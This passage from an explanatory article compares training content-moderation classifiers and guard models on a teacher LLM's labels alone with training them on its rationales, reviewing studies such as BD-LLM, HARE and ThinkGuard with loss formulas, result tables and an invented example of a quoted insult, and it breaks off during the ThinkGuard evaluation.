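# Training content-safety classifiers on a teacher model's rationales or on its labels alone

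## Labels, rationales and what a student might learn from each

A content-safety classifier is a model that reads a piece of text and judges whether it breaks a set of written rules, called the policy. Social platforms run such classifiers on users' posts. Companies that offer chatbots run them on prompts and responses, and engineers call a classifier used this way a guard model. Large language models can do this job with little preparation because they can take the policy as ordinary text, but they are slow and expensive to run on every message. *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. The usual solution is distillation, in which a large model, the teacher, annotates a training set once, and developers then train a much smaller model, the student, on those annotations.

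The teacher labels content "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category of harm, and may add a rationale that explains the label. A label-only student trains on the labels, and a rationale-trained student trains on both labels and rationales. It is an open question whether rationales help a student interpret the policy more faithfully, or whether they also pass on the teacher's bad justifications.

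Once deployed, a student trained on rationales can answer with only a label, or it can write a rationale before each verdict, which takes time and may change the verdict. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, compared the two ways of answering on Chinese-language tasks such as stance detection and topic classification. Their best rationale-trained student with 7 billion parameters averaged 88.8 when it answered directly and 81.8 when it wrote its reasoning first. For a student with half a billion parameters, the scores were 77.0 and 65.5. So if an experiment compares a label-only student that answers directly with a rationale-trained student that writes its reasoning first, both the training data and the way of answering differ.

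### A quoted insult

Take an invented policy with two clauses. It bans attacks on people for their nationality or immigration status, and it allows anyone to quote such an attack in order to report or condemn it. Then take an invented post:

> A man on the 14 bus shouted "go back to your own country, you people are vermin" at my neighbour this morning. The driver did nothing. I've sent the video to the bus company.

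The correct label is "safe" only because of the exception. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating posts that combine images and text, sorts such clauses by the evidence they need. Content rules need visible evidence in the post, context rules need explicit information about the setting, and justification rules need explicit cues about purpose. The ban in the invented policy is a content rule, and the quoted words trigger it. The exception is a justification rule, and its cues are the complaint about the driver and the video sent to the company.

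Suppose the teacher labels the post "safe" and explains that the quoted words attack someone as an immigrant, that the author attributes them to another person and is reporting them, and that the exception therefore applies. This sound rationale could teach the student to find the attack, then check who said the words and why the author repeats them. The same procedure would work for other insults. A student that followed it would also flag a post that quotes the man on the bus and adds that he was right.

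Suppose the teacher writes "safe" again, but explains that the post is calm in tone, contains no slur and describes an everyday event. These claims are roughly true, but they aren't why the policy allows the post. A student that learned this reasoning might allow a politely worded attack, or flag a furious, swearing account of the same bus ride. A student trained only on labels would have received the same correct label without the bad reason.

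The teacher might also give a wrong label and a persuasive rationale for it. It could write "unsafe" and explain that the post compares immigrants to vermin, that the comparison dehumanises them, and that repeating such language spreads it whatever the author intends. Zhang and colleagues print a similar, real rationale from one of their trained students. Given a sentence telling immigrants to stay in their own country, the student correctly wrote that it "contains hate speech and biased content towards immigrants". The same rationale would read just as smoothly under the bus post, even though the verdict would be wrong.

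A student that sees plenty of correctly labelled quotations may treat a single wrong label as noise. The persuasive rationale does more damage in principle, because "whatever the author intends" is a general rule that removes the exception for every quotation. However, a human reviewer can read the rationale to see what went wrong, and can't do that with only the label "unsafe".

The label "safe" doesn't tell a student why a post is safe. The policy's exception would explain the label, but "calm posts are fine" and "anything in quotation marks is fine" would explain it equally well. More labelled examples can rule out some of these explanations. For instance, a post that quotes the insult with approval and is labelled "unsafe" rules out the one about quotation marks. Labels can even force a student to use the policy if the same text appears in training under opposed policies with opposite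 labels, which is how the moderation model CoPE learned. The case for rationales therefore depends partly on how many labelled examples a student needs to learn the right rule.

### Training targets

A language model trains on targets, strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it should produce for a given input. For each token in the target, the training procedure computes a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to that token, and then adjusts the student to make the loss smaller. Write $x$ for the input (the post, and the policy text if the student gets to see it), $y$ for the label, $r$ for the rationale, $f$ for the student and $\ell$ for the loss. Over $N$ training items, a label-only student minimises

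$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i),\, y_i).$$

The most obvious way to add rationales is to put them in front of the label and treat the whole string as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale first}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i),\, [r_i, y_i]).$$

The student generates tokens from left to right, each conditional on those before it, so during training it learns to predict the label from the post and the teacher's rationale. Once deployed, it has no teacher's rationale, so it must write its own and use that to predict the label. Any mistake in its rationale can therefore make the label wrong.

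Reversing the order gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label first}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i),\, [y_i, r_i]).$$

When the student writes the label before the rationale, it predicts the label from the input alone, and the operator can stop generation once the label appears. Training on rationales can still affect the label, but only through the weights, because learning to explain changes the same internal features that produce the label.

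The remaining option splits each item into two tasks. It comes from Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, the paper that gave the method its name. They prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to write reasoning and an answer for each item, and trained students from the T5 family on the output. A prefix on the input marks the task. With the "label" prefix the student should produce the label, and with the "rationale" prefix it should produce the rationale. The loss is a weighted sum:

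$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i),\, r_i).$$

After deployment, the operator uses only the "label" prefix. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a student with 220 million parameters scored 43.6% after training on labels alone, 43.5% after training on rationale and label as one string, and 49.6% after training on them as two separate tasks. The gain was only about one point on commonsense questions and on an easier inference test. On that easier test, though, a two-task student trained on an eighth of the data beat a label-only student trained on all of it. Rationales from a weaker teacher with 20 billion parameters helped less, and Hsieh and colleagues left the effect of rationale quality to future work.

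### How much the label weighs

Training usually averages the loss over every token in the batch. A moderation label may be a single token, while a rationale can run to several paragraphs. A one-token label makes up about 0.3% of the target when the rationale is 300 tokens long, and about 6% when it is 15 tokens long. The label's share of the loss can differ from its share of the tokens, because tokens the student already predicts with confidence add almost nothing to the loss. Even so, a student trained on long rationales can reduce its loss a great deal by learning to write like the teacher while hardly improving at predicting the label.

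Shi and colleagues make this point directly: under the usual averaging, long rationales "overwhelm labels". Splitting the work into two prefixed tasks doesn't cure the imbalance if the tokens of both tasks go into one pool. Averaging each task over its own tokens does. With $T_i$ tokens in the label of item $i$ and $T'_i$ in its rationale, their balanced loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell(f(x_i), y_{it}) \;+\; \frac{1}{\sum_i T'_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T'_i}\ell(f(x_i), r_{it}).$$

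The label term now has the same weight as the rationale term, however long the rationale is. Shi and colleagues trained students of several sizes each way and had all of them answer directly. The table gives average scores over five tasks.

| Student size (parameters) | Label only | Label, then rationale | Two tasks, pooled loss | Two tasks, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
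| 7 billion | 88.5 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| 32 billion | 91.4 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 91.8 |

The same rationales hurt or helped depending on how the loss counted them, and only averaging the label and rationale losses separately beat label-only training consistently. The gain shrank to a few tenths of a point in the larger students. When Shi and colleagues varied the balance between the two losses, equal weights did best.

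Other experiments found that a plain label-then-rationale target helps. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small students on English question answering. One student, OpenAI's early GPT-2 model, scored 63.1% on commonsense questions after label-only training, 67.2% with the rationale before the label and 70.9% with the rationale after it. The rationales averaged 36 tokens, so a one-token label would make up nearly 3% of the target. Short rationales may partly explain the better result, though the tasks, languages and model families also differ.

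In moderation, Zhang and colleagues used a loss that balances the two parts and adds a filter. They averaged the label loss and the rationale loss over their own tokens and gave them equal weight. Where human labels were available, they trained on the human label and kept the teacher's rationale only if the teacher's label matched it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\Big(\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = \hat{y}_i]\;\ell(f(x_i), r_i)\Big),$$

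where $\hat{y}_i$ is the teacher's label, $y_i$ the human one, and the bracketed term is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. Applied to the bus post, the filter throws out the persuasive argument for "unsafe". It keeps the explanation that the post is safe because it is calm, since the label there is correct. Without human labels there is nothing to filter on, and both go into training.

### Rationales written with and without the answer

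Developers often have good labels from human annotators and lack only the explanations. They can show the teacher the correct label and ask it to explain why that label applies, which produces an answer-conditioned rationale, or they can withhold the label and have the teacher choose one itself, which produces an answer-blind rationale.

Shi and colleagues had annotators score samples of rationales and found that showing the teacher the correct label raised their quality considerably, probably because the teacher no longer had to solve the task while explaining it. The risk is that the teacher will justify the label with any reason that fits. If it is told that the bus post is "safe", it can cite the calm tone as easily as the quotation exception. Moderation labels are very short answers, and Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Student, Many Teachers* that the risk is greatest when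 the answer is short, because the teacher then has no intermediate steps to follow and makes up a derivation that reaches the given answer.

There is also a mismatch between training and use. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, put it in terms of probabilities. The teacher draws its reasoning from $P(R \mid Q, A)$, the distribution given both question and answer, while the student in service has to draw from $P(R \mid Q)$. To measure how far the answer steers the writing, they compare the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

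$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\Big[H(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})) - H(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t}))\Big].$$

$H$ is entropy, so a high value means that seeing the answer made the text that followed much more predictable. Telling the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap between its wording and the answer, but raised the steering score from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. A developer who checks such rationales for tell-tale phrases would be wrongly reassured. Peng and colleagues found that one student model's score on a mathematics contest fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on answer-conditioned reasoning, a drop they attribute partly to the lack of comparable mathematics in the training data.

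Seeing the label does not always change a teacher's rationale much. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of models that judge how persuasive an image is, compared rationales the same teacher wrote with and without the label. They were about 92% similar on two automatic measures of meaning. But the comparison covered only items where the teacher also reached the correct label unaided, and it probably had decent reasons for those. The bus post example matters most when the teacher would have called the post "unsafe" without seeing the label.

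### Following the policy and explaining the verdict

Policy fidelity is how closely a model's verdicts follow the policy as written, including when the policy changes. Explanation faithfulness is how accurately a rationale describes what produced the verdict. A student could apply the quotation exception correctly on thousands of posts but explain each verdict by saying that the post was calm. Its policy fidelity would be high, but its explanations would be unfaithful. Another student could flag every quoted insult and say that it does so, in which case its explanation would be faithful even though its verdicts violate the policy.

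It is hard to judge from a rationale's text whether it is faithful. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) defines a spurious post-hoc rationale as one that a model constructs after the fact to fit the input and output, and that doesn't reflect what caused the prediction. The paper also points out that the answer can be equally probable given the input and either a faithful or a spurious rationale, so observation alone can't distinguish the two. Factual accuracy is a separate question from faithfulness. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) studied distillation for medical question answering and found that the student's answers improved while the factual quality of its written steps fell. The student's probability for its answer before any reasoning also dropped, from 0.75 to 0.64, which is evidence against the explanation that it had begun to settle on an answer first and justify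 it afterwards.

Policy fidelity is easier to test, because one can change something that should affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. *JPO* (2026), a project on predicting criminal judgments, is a good example. Legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug, then counted how often the model's cited article, charge or sentence changed as the law requires. Students did markedly better when the teacher had reasoned forward from the facts than when it had started from the judgment, although both teachers had seen the judgment. The equivalent edit to the bus post is to replace its last sentence with "About time someone said it", which should change the label to "unsafe". Deleting the exception from the policy, with the original post unchanged, should also change the label to "unsafe".

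That last test makes sense only if the student receives the policy as part of its input. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, a paper on language models in business software, prove that when the correct output depends on information outside the input, any predictor that sees only the input has an error rate above zero. If two policies disagree about the bus post, a student that sees only the post must be wrong under one of them, whatever rationales it was trained on. Including the policy in the input doesn't ensure that the student uses it. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) tested students on matched versions of a document that support different answers, and found that distillation can raise accuracy without a corresponding change in how much the student relies on the document. Ordinary test items don't show how much the student relies on the document, because the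 document usually supports the answer the student already prefers.

### Two measures of performance

Most moderation studies report F1. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A classifier can have a respectable F1 while ignoring a clause of the policy. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful posts and 900 harmless ones, and a classifier flags 120, of which 80 are harmful. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.73. Suppose also that the policy exempts posts that quote an insult in order to report it, and that the set contains ten of these. If the classifier flags all ten as well as the original 120, its F1 falls only to 0.70, although it has failed every case that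 the exemption covers.

F1 also depends on how common harm is in the test set. The classifier above, before the ten extra errors, wrongly flagged 40 of 900 harmless posts, or 4.4%. On a platform where one post in a thousand is harmful, the same classifier would flag 800 posts correctly and 44,400 mistakenly in every million. Operators who find that unacceptable raise the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a post. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful posts the classifier still flags when the threshold is set so that it flags at most 1% of harmless posts, here nine of the 900. If it still flags 45 of the 100 harmful posts, its recall is 45%. Two students with the same F1 can differ widely on this measure.

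### Two hypotheses

A rationale may show the student how the teacher got from the policy to the verdict, which the label leaves out. Singh and colleagues argue formally that if the teacher goes from input $X$ through reasoning $R$ to output $Y$, then usually $H(R \mid X, Y) > 0$, meaning that the reasoning is still uncertain even when the input and answer are known. A student trained on answers alone has to infer the rule, and a small student will tend to learn a shortcut that works on typical inputs. The argument is weaker than the notation makes it look, because it covers only one item at a time, and many well-chosen labels can rule out a shortcut that a single label permits. Singh and colleagues also grant that written rationales may not match the teacher's real computation, and they give this as a reason to leave rationales out sometimes.

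Some evidence suggests that rationales help students generalize. Shi and colleagues tested students on kinds of task that were absent from training, and those trained on rationales with the balanced loss beat label-only students on all four tasks. On Chinese linguistics, the half-billion-parameter student rose from 26.9 to 41.1, while the 7-billion-parameter student gained less than a point. Handling a new task is different from applying a new policy, but both require the student to go beyond the cases it has seen.

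The sceptical hypothesis is that rationales help for reasons that have little to do with reasoning, and that students also pick up the teacher's bad justifications. Wadhwa and colleagues supply the best support for the first claim. When they shuffled the words of each rationale and placed them after the label, GPT-2 scored 69.6% on commonsense questions, compared with 70.9% with intact rationales and 63.1% with none. Keeping only the 15 tokens that most influenced the label worked as well as keeping the full text, but 15 words that merely resembled the label gave almost no improvement, so the content of the rationale matters even where its logic doesn't. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), whose students use rationales only in training, is consistent with this, since removing rationales or misaligning them with the labels cut accuracy substantially. Coherence does matter when the student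 writes the rationale before the label. With shuffled rationales in that position, GPT-2's score fell from 67.2% to 34.6%.

Applied to moderation, the hypotheses lead to different expectations.

| Test items | Hopeful hypothesis | Sceptical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar policies | A small gain, or the same accuracy from fewer examples | Perhaps the same gain, with scrambled rationales doing about as well |
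| Changed policies | The rationale-trained student follows the new text more often than the label-only student | Both fall back by similar amounts, and the rationale-trained student gives reasons from the old policy |
| Items the teacher misjudges | Sound rationales on other items outweigh the bad one, and the student makes fewer of the teacher's mistakes | The student repeats the mistake and extends it to similar items, more than a label-only student would |

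Familiar policies are the weakest test because a better score there is consistent with both hypotheses. Changed policies are a much stronger test, provided the student can see the policy. The test set also needs labels from people who have applied the policy for the items the teacher misjudges. If the teacher's labels are the answer key, a student that wrongly flags the bus post is marked correct.

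## Toxicity detectors trained on ChatGPT's explanations

The early moderation experiment closest to this question dates from December 2023. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Amazon trained small toxicity detectors on ChatGPT's output, varying both the labels and the rationales. They called their system BD-LLM, for bootstrapping and distilling large language models. Bootstrapping here means changing the prompt to get better answers from the teacher, without retraining it.

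### Asking the teacher again

The prompting method, Decision-Tree-of-Thought, first prompts the teacher to classify a text as toxic or not. If the teacher's response has low confidence, the program prompts it again with a narrower definition of harm, and can repeat this step further down the tree. This is meant to produce a better label and a more specific rationale, since the teacher has to identify the kind of harm. The method raised the accuracy of the large models by up to 4.6 points.

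For the post from the previous section, in which a passenger reports an insult shouted at a neighbour on a bus, the second question might be whether the text attacks people for their nationality. That would direct ChatGPT to the right clause of the policy, but narrower definitions of harm won't lead it to the exception for quotations unless they include it. The program also asks a second question only when ChatGPT's first answer is uncertain, so it won't ask one if ChatGPT labels the post toxic with high confidence.

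### Six students on one dataset

Zhang and colleagues trained the main student, a 3-billion-parameter model, on either human labels or ChatGPT's labels. They combined each set of labels with no rationales, ordinary chain-of-thought rationales (in which the teacher reasons step by step) or rationales from the improved prompts. The student gives its label before its rationale, so rationales can affect its labels only through training.

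The table gives accuracy on Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.

| Labels used in training | No rationales | Ordinary rationales | Improved rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's | 81.90 | 81.79 | 84.00 |
| Human | 84.99 | 87.31 | 87.53 |

These percentages fit a test set of 906 posts. On that basis, the student trained on ChatGPT's labels classified one fewer post correctly when ordinary rationales were added, and 19 more when improved rationales were added. With human labels, the gains were 21 posts with ordinary rationales and 23 with improved ones. The elaborate prompting used to improve the rationales therefore made a large difference only with ChatGPT's labels.

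One possible reason is that the labels in the first row changed along with the rationales. A better prompt improves the rationales, but it also makes the labels more accurate. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the three students in that row trained on the same set of ChatGPT labels. If each prompt produced its own labels, the student with improved rationales also learned from fewer wrong labels, which may explain some or all of its 19 posts. The second row doesn't have this problem because the human labels stay fixed.

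The other possible reason is the filter, which works only with human labels. When the teacher disagrees with the human label, the student trains on the human label without the rationale. This removes many of the worst ordinary rationales, so the improved prompts have less to fix. Both explanations fit the table. Training another pair of students on the same ChatGPT labels but with different rationales would have distinguished between them.

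Even the second row doesn't isolate the effect of rationale quality. A more accurate teacher agrees with the human annotators more often, so more of its rationales pass the filter, and the student with improved rationales probably trained on more of them as well as better ones.

Zhang and colleagues give one result for each condition, without repeated runs or error bars. If two students labeled 80 of the 906 posts differently, chance in the choice of test posts would often produce a gap of about nine posts in either direction. The gap of two posts is therefore no evidence of a difference, but the gap of 21 is probably not due to the choice of test posts. Accuracy can also shift with the random seed used in training, and one run doesn't show by how much.

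### Fewer false alarms

The students' results also imply that all six caught the same number of toxic posts on Toxigen, 332. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues probably set each student's threshold to catch about 90% of the toxic posts, then measured accuracy at that threshold. If so, the whole gain in accuracy comes from flagging fewer harmless posts. With human labels, ordinary rationales would have cut false alarms from about 100 to about 80, out of roughly 540 harmless posts.

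That is the kind of improvement operators want, but the student still flags about one in seven harmless posts, which is far too many for a platform where most posts are harmless.

### The 16.9-point gain

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that students trained on the improved rationales beat the baselines by up to 16.9% in accuracy. That figure comes from DHate, a dataset of posts that people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier. The best student scored 86.40 there, the label-only student scored 85.00, and ChatGPT, prompted without any training, scored 69.50. Of the 16.9 points, 15.5 come from training a model on the task at all, and 1.4 come from adding rationales, which is 14 posts on a test set of 1,000.

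A student 60 times smaller than the usual large models did better than its teacher, ChatGPT. This matters to a company that wants to replace an expensive model with a cheap one, but it isn't evidence that training on rationales helps.

### Moving to other datasets

The most interesting results come from students trained on Toxigen and tested on other datasets. Zhang and colleagues measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

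With ChatGPT's labels, training on ordinary rationales lowered AUC from 75.36 to 71.48 on SBIC, a collection of social media posts annotated for social bias, and from 74.96 to 70.99 on DHate, but raised it on one of Amazon's own datasets. The improved rationales raised AUC on all three datasets.

On Toxigen itself, the student trained on those same ordinary rationales had classified one fewer post correctly out of 906. A developer who tested only on Toxigen would have thought the rationales harmless and missed a drop of about four points elsewhere. This fits the sceptical hypothesis fairly well. No filter had removed the rationales for ChatGPT's mistakes, and the student may have learned justifications that worked on Toxigen's statements but not on posts from other datasets. However, the rise on Amazon's data doesn't fit this explanation, and with one run per condition, the drops could partly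 be bad luck.

The gains from improved rationales may also come from better labels, so they aren't clear support for the hopeful hypothesis. Replacing ChatGPT's labels with human ones, without any rationales, raised AUC on DHate from 74.96 to 77.75. Adding improved rationales to the human labels then left it at 77.54. In this condition, where the labels certainly stayed the same, the rationales didn't help the student on DHate.

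Testing on another dataset is also only a rough substitute for changing the policy. The writers, the topics and the annotators' idea of toxicity all change at once, so a student may do better because it handles unfamiliar slang, not because it follows a rule more closely. These results also don't show whether the students beat ChatGPT on unfamiliar data, because Zhang and colleagues set the students' AUC beside ChatGPT's accuracy, and the two measures aren't comparable.

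### HARE

*HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison on hate speech a month earlier. The teacher was GPT-3.5, and the students were mostly Flan-T5 models, which Google had trained to follow instructions. Some students learned from human labels alone, and others from the same labels followed by GPT-3.5's rationales, so here too the student gives its label before its rationale. The table gives F1 for the hateful class, with answer-blind rationales, which GPT-3.5 wrote without seeing the human labels.

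| Student | SBIC, labels only | SBIC, with rationales | Implicit Hate, labels only | Implicit Hate, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 small | 84.05 | 85.18 | 71.98 | 73.29 |
| Flan-T5 base | 83.71 | 85.46 | 72.17 | 74.84 |
| Flan-T5 large | 82.84 | 86.16 | 72.92 | 74.62 |

Rationales helped in every row, by one to three points. This is better evidence than BD-LLM's first row, but the rationale-trained and label-only students may not have had equal amounts of training. Yang and colleagues collected four rationales for each SBIC post and eight for each Implicit Hate post. If each rationale became a separate training example, the rationale-trained students were trained on each label several times as often as the label-only students. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs either.

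They also tried the brief notes that human annotators had written about whom each post targets and what it implies. Students trained to produce these notes did little better than label-only students. Students trained on full explanations that GPT-3.5 had expanded from the notes did about as well as those trained on its unaided rationales. For the large student, F1 was lower on SBIC (85.57) and higher on Implicit Hate (76.71). Because the notes reveal that a post is hateful, the expanded explanations were in effect answer-conditioned rationales, and they did not visibly harm accuracy.

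Yang and colleagues then tested the large SBIC students on two unfamiliar datasets. On DynaHate, which Zhang and colleagues call DHate, rationales raised accuracy from 64.35 to 68.06 and F1 from 67.41 to 75.15. These figures imply that for every 1,000 posts, the rationale-trained student caught about 114 more hateful ones but wrongly flagged about 77 more harmless ones, which is why F1 rose about twice as much as accuracy. On HateXplain, it caught about 37 more hateful posts per 1,000 and wrongly flagged about 26 fewer harmless ones.

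So the gain on DynaHate comes partly from flagging posts more readily. When Yang and colleagues read failures on SBIC, they also found that their students had become more sensitive to potentially harmful terms and sometimes flagged posts for that reason. Such a student would very likely flag the passenger's report of the insult on the bus. It would score well on a test set full of hateful posts but handle the policy's exceptions worse than before.

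### Dropping rationales when the teacher's label is wrong

Yang and colleagues used the same filter as Zhang and colleagues. Piot and Parapar (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Explainable Hate Speech Detection via Model Distillation*, went further and discarded every post on which the teacher disagreed with the human label. Their teacher, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, matched the human label on 2,296 of 2,993 posts, and their student, the 8-billion-parameter version, trained only on those. This excluded about a quarter of the data, probably including many of the posts where the rules are hardest to apply. The other two projects avoided that loss by keeping the human label.

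Piot and Parapar justify the filter on the grounds that a teacher that gives the correct label is more likely to have explained it correctly. This is plausible, but a correct label doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. One rationale that passed Yang and colleagues' filter is for a joke that white people own pets because they can no longer own people. The annotators marked the joke as offensive because it implies that Black people are inferior or should be slaves. GPT-3.5 also labeled it offensive, but on the grounds that it stereotypes white people and makes light of slavery. Yang and colleagues present this as a strength, since the teacher's rationale included something the annotators had left out. But the filter compares only labels, so it can't detect that the reasons differ. Under a policy that protects only some groups, or that treats jokes about slavery differently from stereotypes,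 those reasons would lead to different labels for other posts.

Piot and Parapar point out that Zhang and colleagues assessed rationales only by checking whether a student had written more than a bare yes or no. They asked three annotators to judge each model's explanations for 100 posts. Every part of the explanation was correct for 92% of posts with the teacher and 91% with the trained student. The same small model scored 83% before training, so the student had learned to explain in a way that people accept.

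One post mocks married women who share advice about strong relationships and ends with the countdown "Single in 3-2-1". The teacher classified it as harmless humour. The student correctly classified it as hateful, but wrongly explained the countdown as mockery of single people rather than a prediction of a break-up. This error would not lower the student's accuracy score, which measures only whether the label is correct.

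Piot and Parapar also report that their student reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the teacher and 0.75 for the untrained small model. They credit the rationales with part of the improvement, but they didn't train the same student on labels alone, so most of it could come from the more than 2,000 labelled examples. The same is true of BD-LLM's 16.9-point gain, most of which could also come from labels.

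### Student size

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison with smaller students, down to 220 million parameters, and found that smaller students gained less from rationales. A small model may have too little capacity to learn to explain and classify at the same time.

The HARE results only partly agree. On SBIC, the gain in F1 grew from 1.1 points in the smallest student to 3.3 in the largest, but about half of that growth came from the label-only students getting worse as they got bigger. On Implicit Hate, the middle student gained most. Even the smallest student, with well under 220 million parameters, gained on both datasets.

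In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) found a sharper cut-off by model size. They trained models on 52,000 posts with explanations GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing the human labels, then tested them on new datasets. Models with 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters showed no clear improvement, while models with 3 billion or more mostly improved. The 780-million-parameter model was Flan-T5 large, the same student that gained most from rationales on SBIC in HARE. The results probably differ because Nghiem and Daumé had their models write the explanation before the label, so a poor explanation could lead to a wrong label. They also compared their trained models with untrained ones, not with students trained on labels alone, so the results can't show what the explanations added.

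The teacher's size may also matter. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared large and small teachers in mathematics. A student with 70 billion parameters averaged 6.7 points higher after learning from a 70-billion-parameter teacher than from an 8-billion-parameter one. Students with 1 billion parameters or fewer did slightly worse with the larger teacher. If moderation works the same way, a stronger teacher's longer and subtler rationales might not help the smallest classifiers. None of the toxicity experiments above tested this.

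### Newer teachers and students

All of these models are old. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in September 2024 the company shut down the exact GPT-3.5 version used for HARE, and it has scheduled the last general-purpose GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in October 2026, with a GPT-5.6 model as its replacement. In October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, which later projects used as a teacher, is due to be shut down on 14 January 2027. Current teachers make far fewer mistakes than the ChatGPT of 2023, which got about three in ten DHate posts wrong, so these early training sets probably contain a much higher share of bad rationales than one made today would.

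The student models have also changed, and most now start as small general-purpose language models that can take in long instructions. *SPAR-Hate* (2026), which detects hate speech in two languages, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba first on the teacher's reasoning and finally on the teacher's structured answers alone. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses a 9-billion-parameter student that takes the policy as part of its input.

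Some developers still prefer older, cheaper designs, and they have the same difficulty showing what rationales contribute. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, trained a compact classifier called RAKSHAK to sort chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six categories. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote rationales for 5,000 training messages. RAKSHAK's F1, averaged over the categories, was 3.7 points higher than that of a simpler classifier trained on the same messages and labels. But RAKSHAK's training also included two other additions, and Karki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the rationales.

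RAKSHAK also uses the rationales differently. During training, it takes them as input alongside the message instead of learning to write them. Once deployed, it classifies messages without them. Karki and colleagues' sample rationale ends by naming the category, so on those 5,000 messages the classifier could copy the answer from the rationale and learn very little about the message.

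## ThinkGuard: the verdict first, then the explanation

In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the label-only control that Piot and Parapar lacked. ThinkGuard is Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, further trained on 15,000 items from the BeaverTails dataset. Each item is a prompt and a chatbot's response, which human annotators marked as safe or assigned to one or more categories of harm. The control is Llama Guard 3 trained on the labels without the rationales.

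### Two rounds

The rationales came from two teachers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Both teachers received the human label before explaining it, so the rationales are answer-conditioned. Wen and colleagues call them critiques.

They turned each item into a conversation of two rounds. In the first, the student gives its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories if the verdict is "unsafe". In the second, it explains the verdict. The loss adds the two rounds together:

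$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t},\, x,\, y),$$

where $x$ is the conversation to judge, $y$ the verdict and $r$ the rationale. The second term is conditional on $y$, so the student learns to write a rationale for a verdict that is already there. During training that verdict is always the human one, and the rationale always defends it. The student never sees a rationale that disagrees with the verdict above it, and once deployed it will probably defend a wrong verdict as readily as a right one.

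The formula has no weights to balance its two terms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ThinkGuard against their own guard model in *REALGUARD*, and ThinkGuard's verdicts averaged about 7 tokens and its explanations 433. If the training rationales were about as long, the verdict made up less than 2% of the target. Shi and colleagues found that students trained with this sort of imbalance did worse than students trained on labels alone, so it is a little surprising that ThinkGuard gained anything.

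### Why the explanation can't change the verdict

Like the other students that write the label first, ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation can't affect the verdict. Any advantage over the label-only student must therefore come from training. Skipping the explanation saves most of the running time, because in Liu and colleagues' test the verdict took 38 milliseconds and the explanation another 1,453.

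Putting the verdict first makes the explanations less trustworthy. *SCOTT* (2023), a distillation method for question answering, has student models write the rationale before the answer, on the grounds that a rationale written afterwards plays no part in the decision and so may not be faithful to it.

An experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues suggests how training on such rationales could still improve the verdict. They trained GPT-2 on question answering and measured how many layers it needed before it favoured the final answer. The label-only student didn't give the answer a probability above 0.6 until layer 44, whereas a student trained to write the rationale after the answer did so by layer 32 in 80% of cases. Learning to explain had therefore changed the processing that comes before the answer. However, they used only questions that all the students got right, so this measures confidence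 and not accuracy.

### ThinkGuard and its control

Wen and colleagues tested both students on BeaverTails and on three datasets that neither had trained on. They report F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

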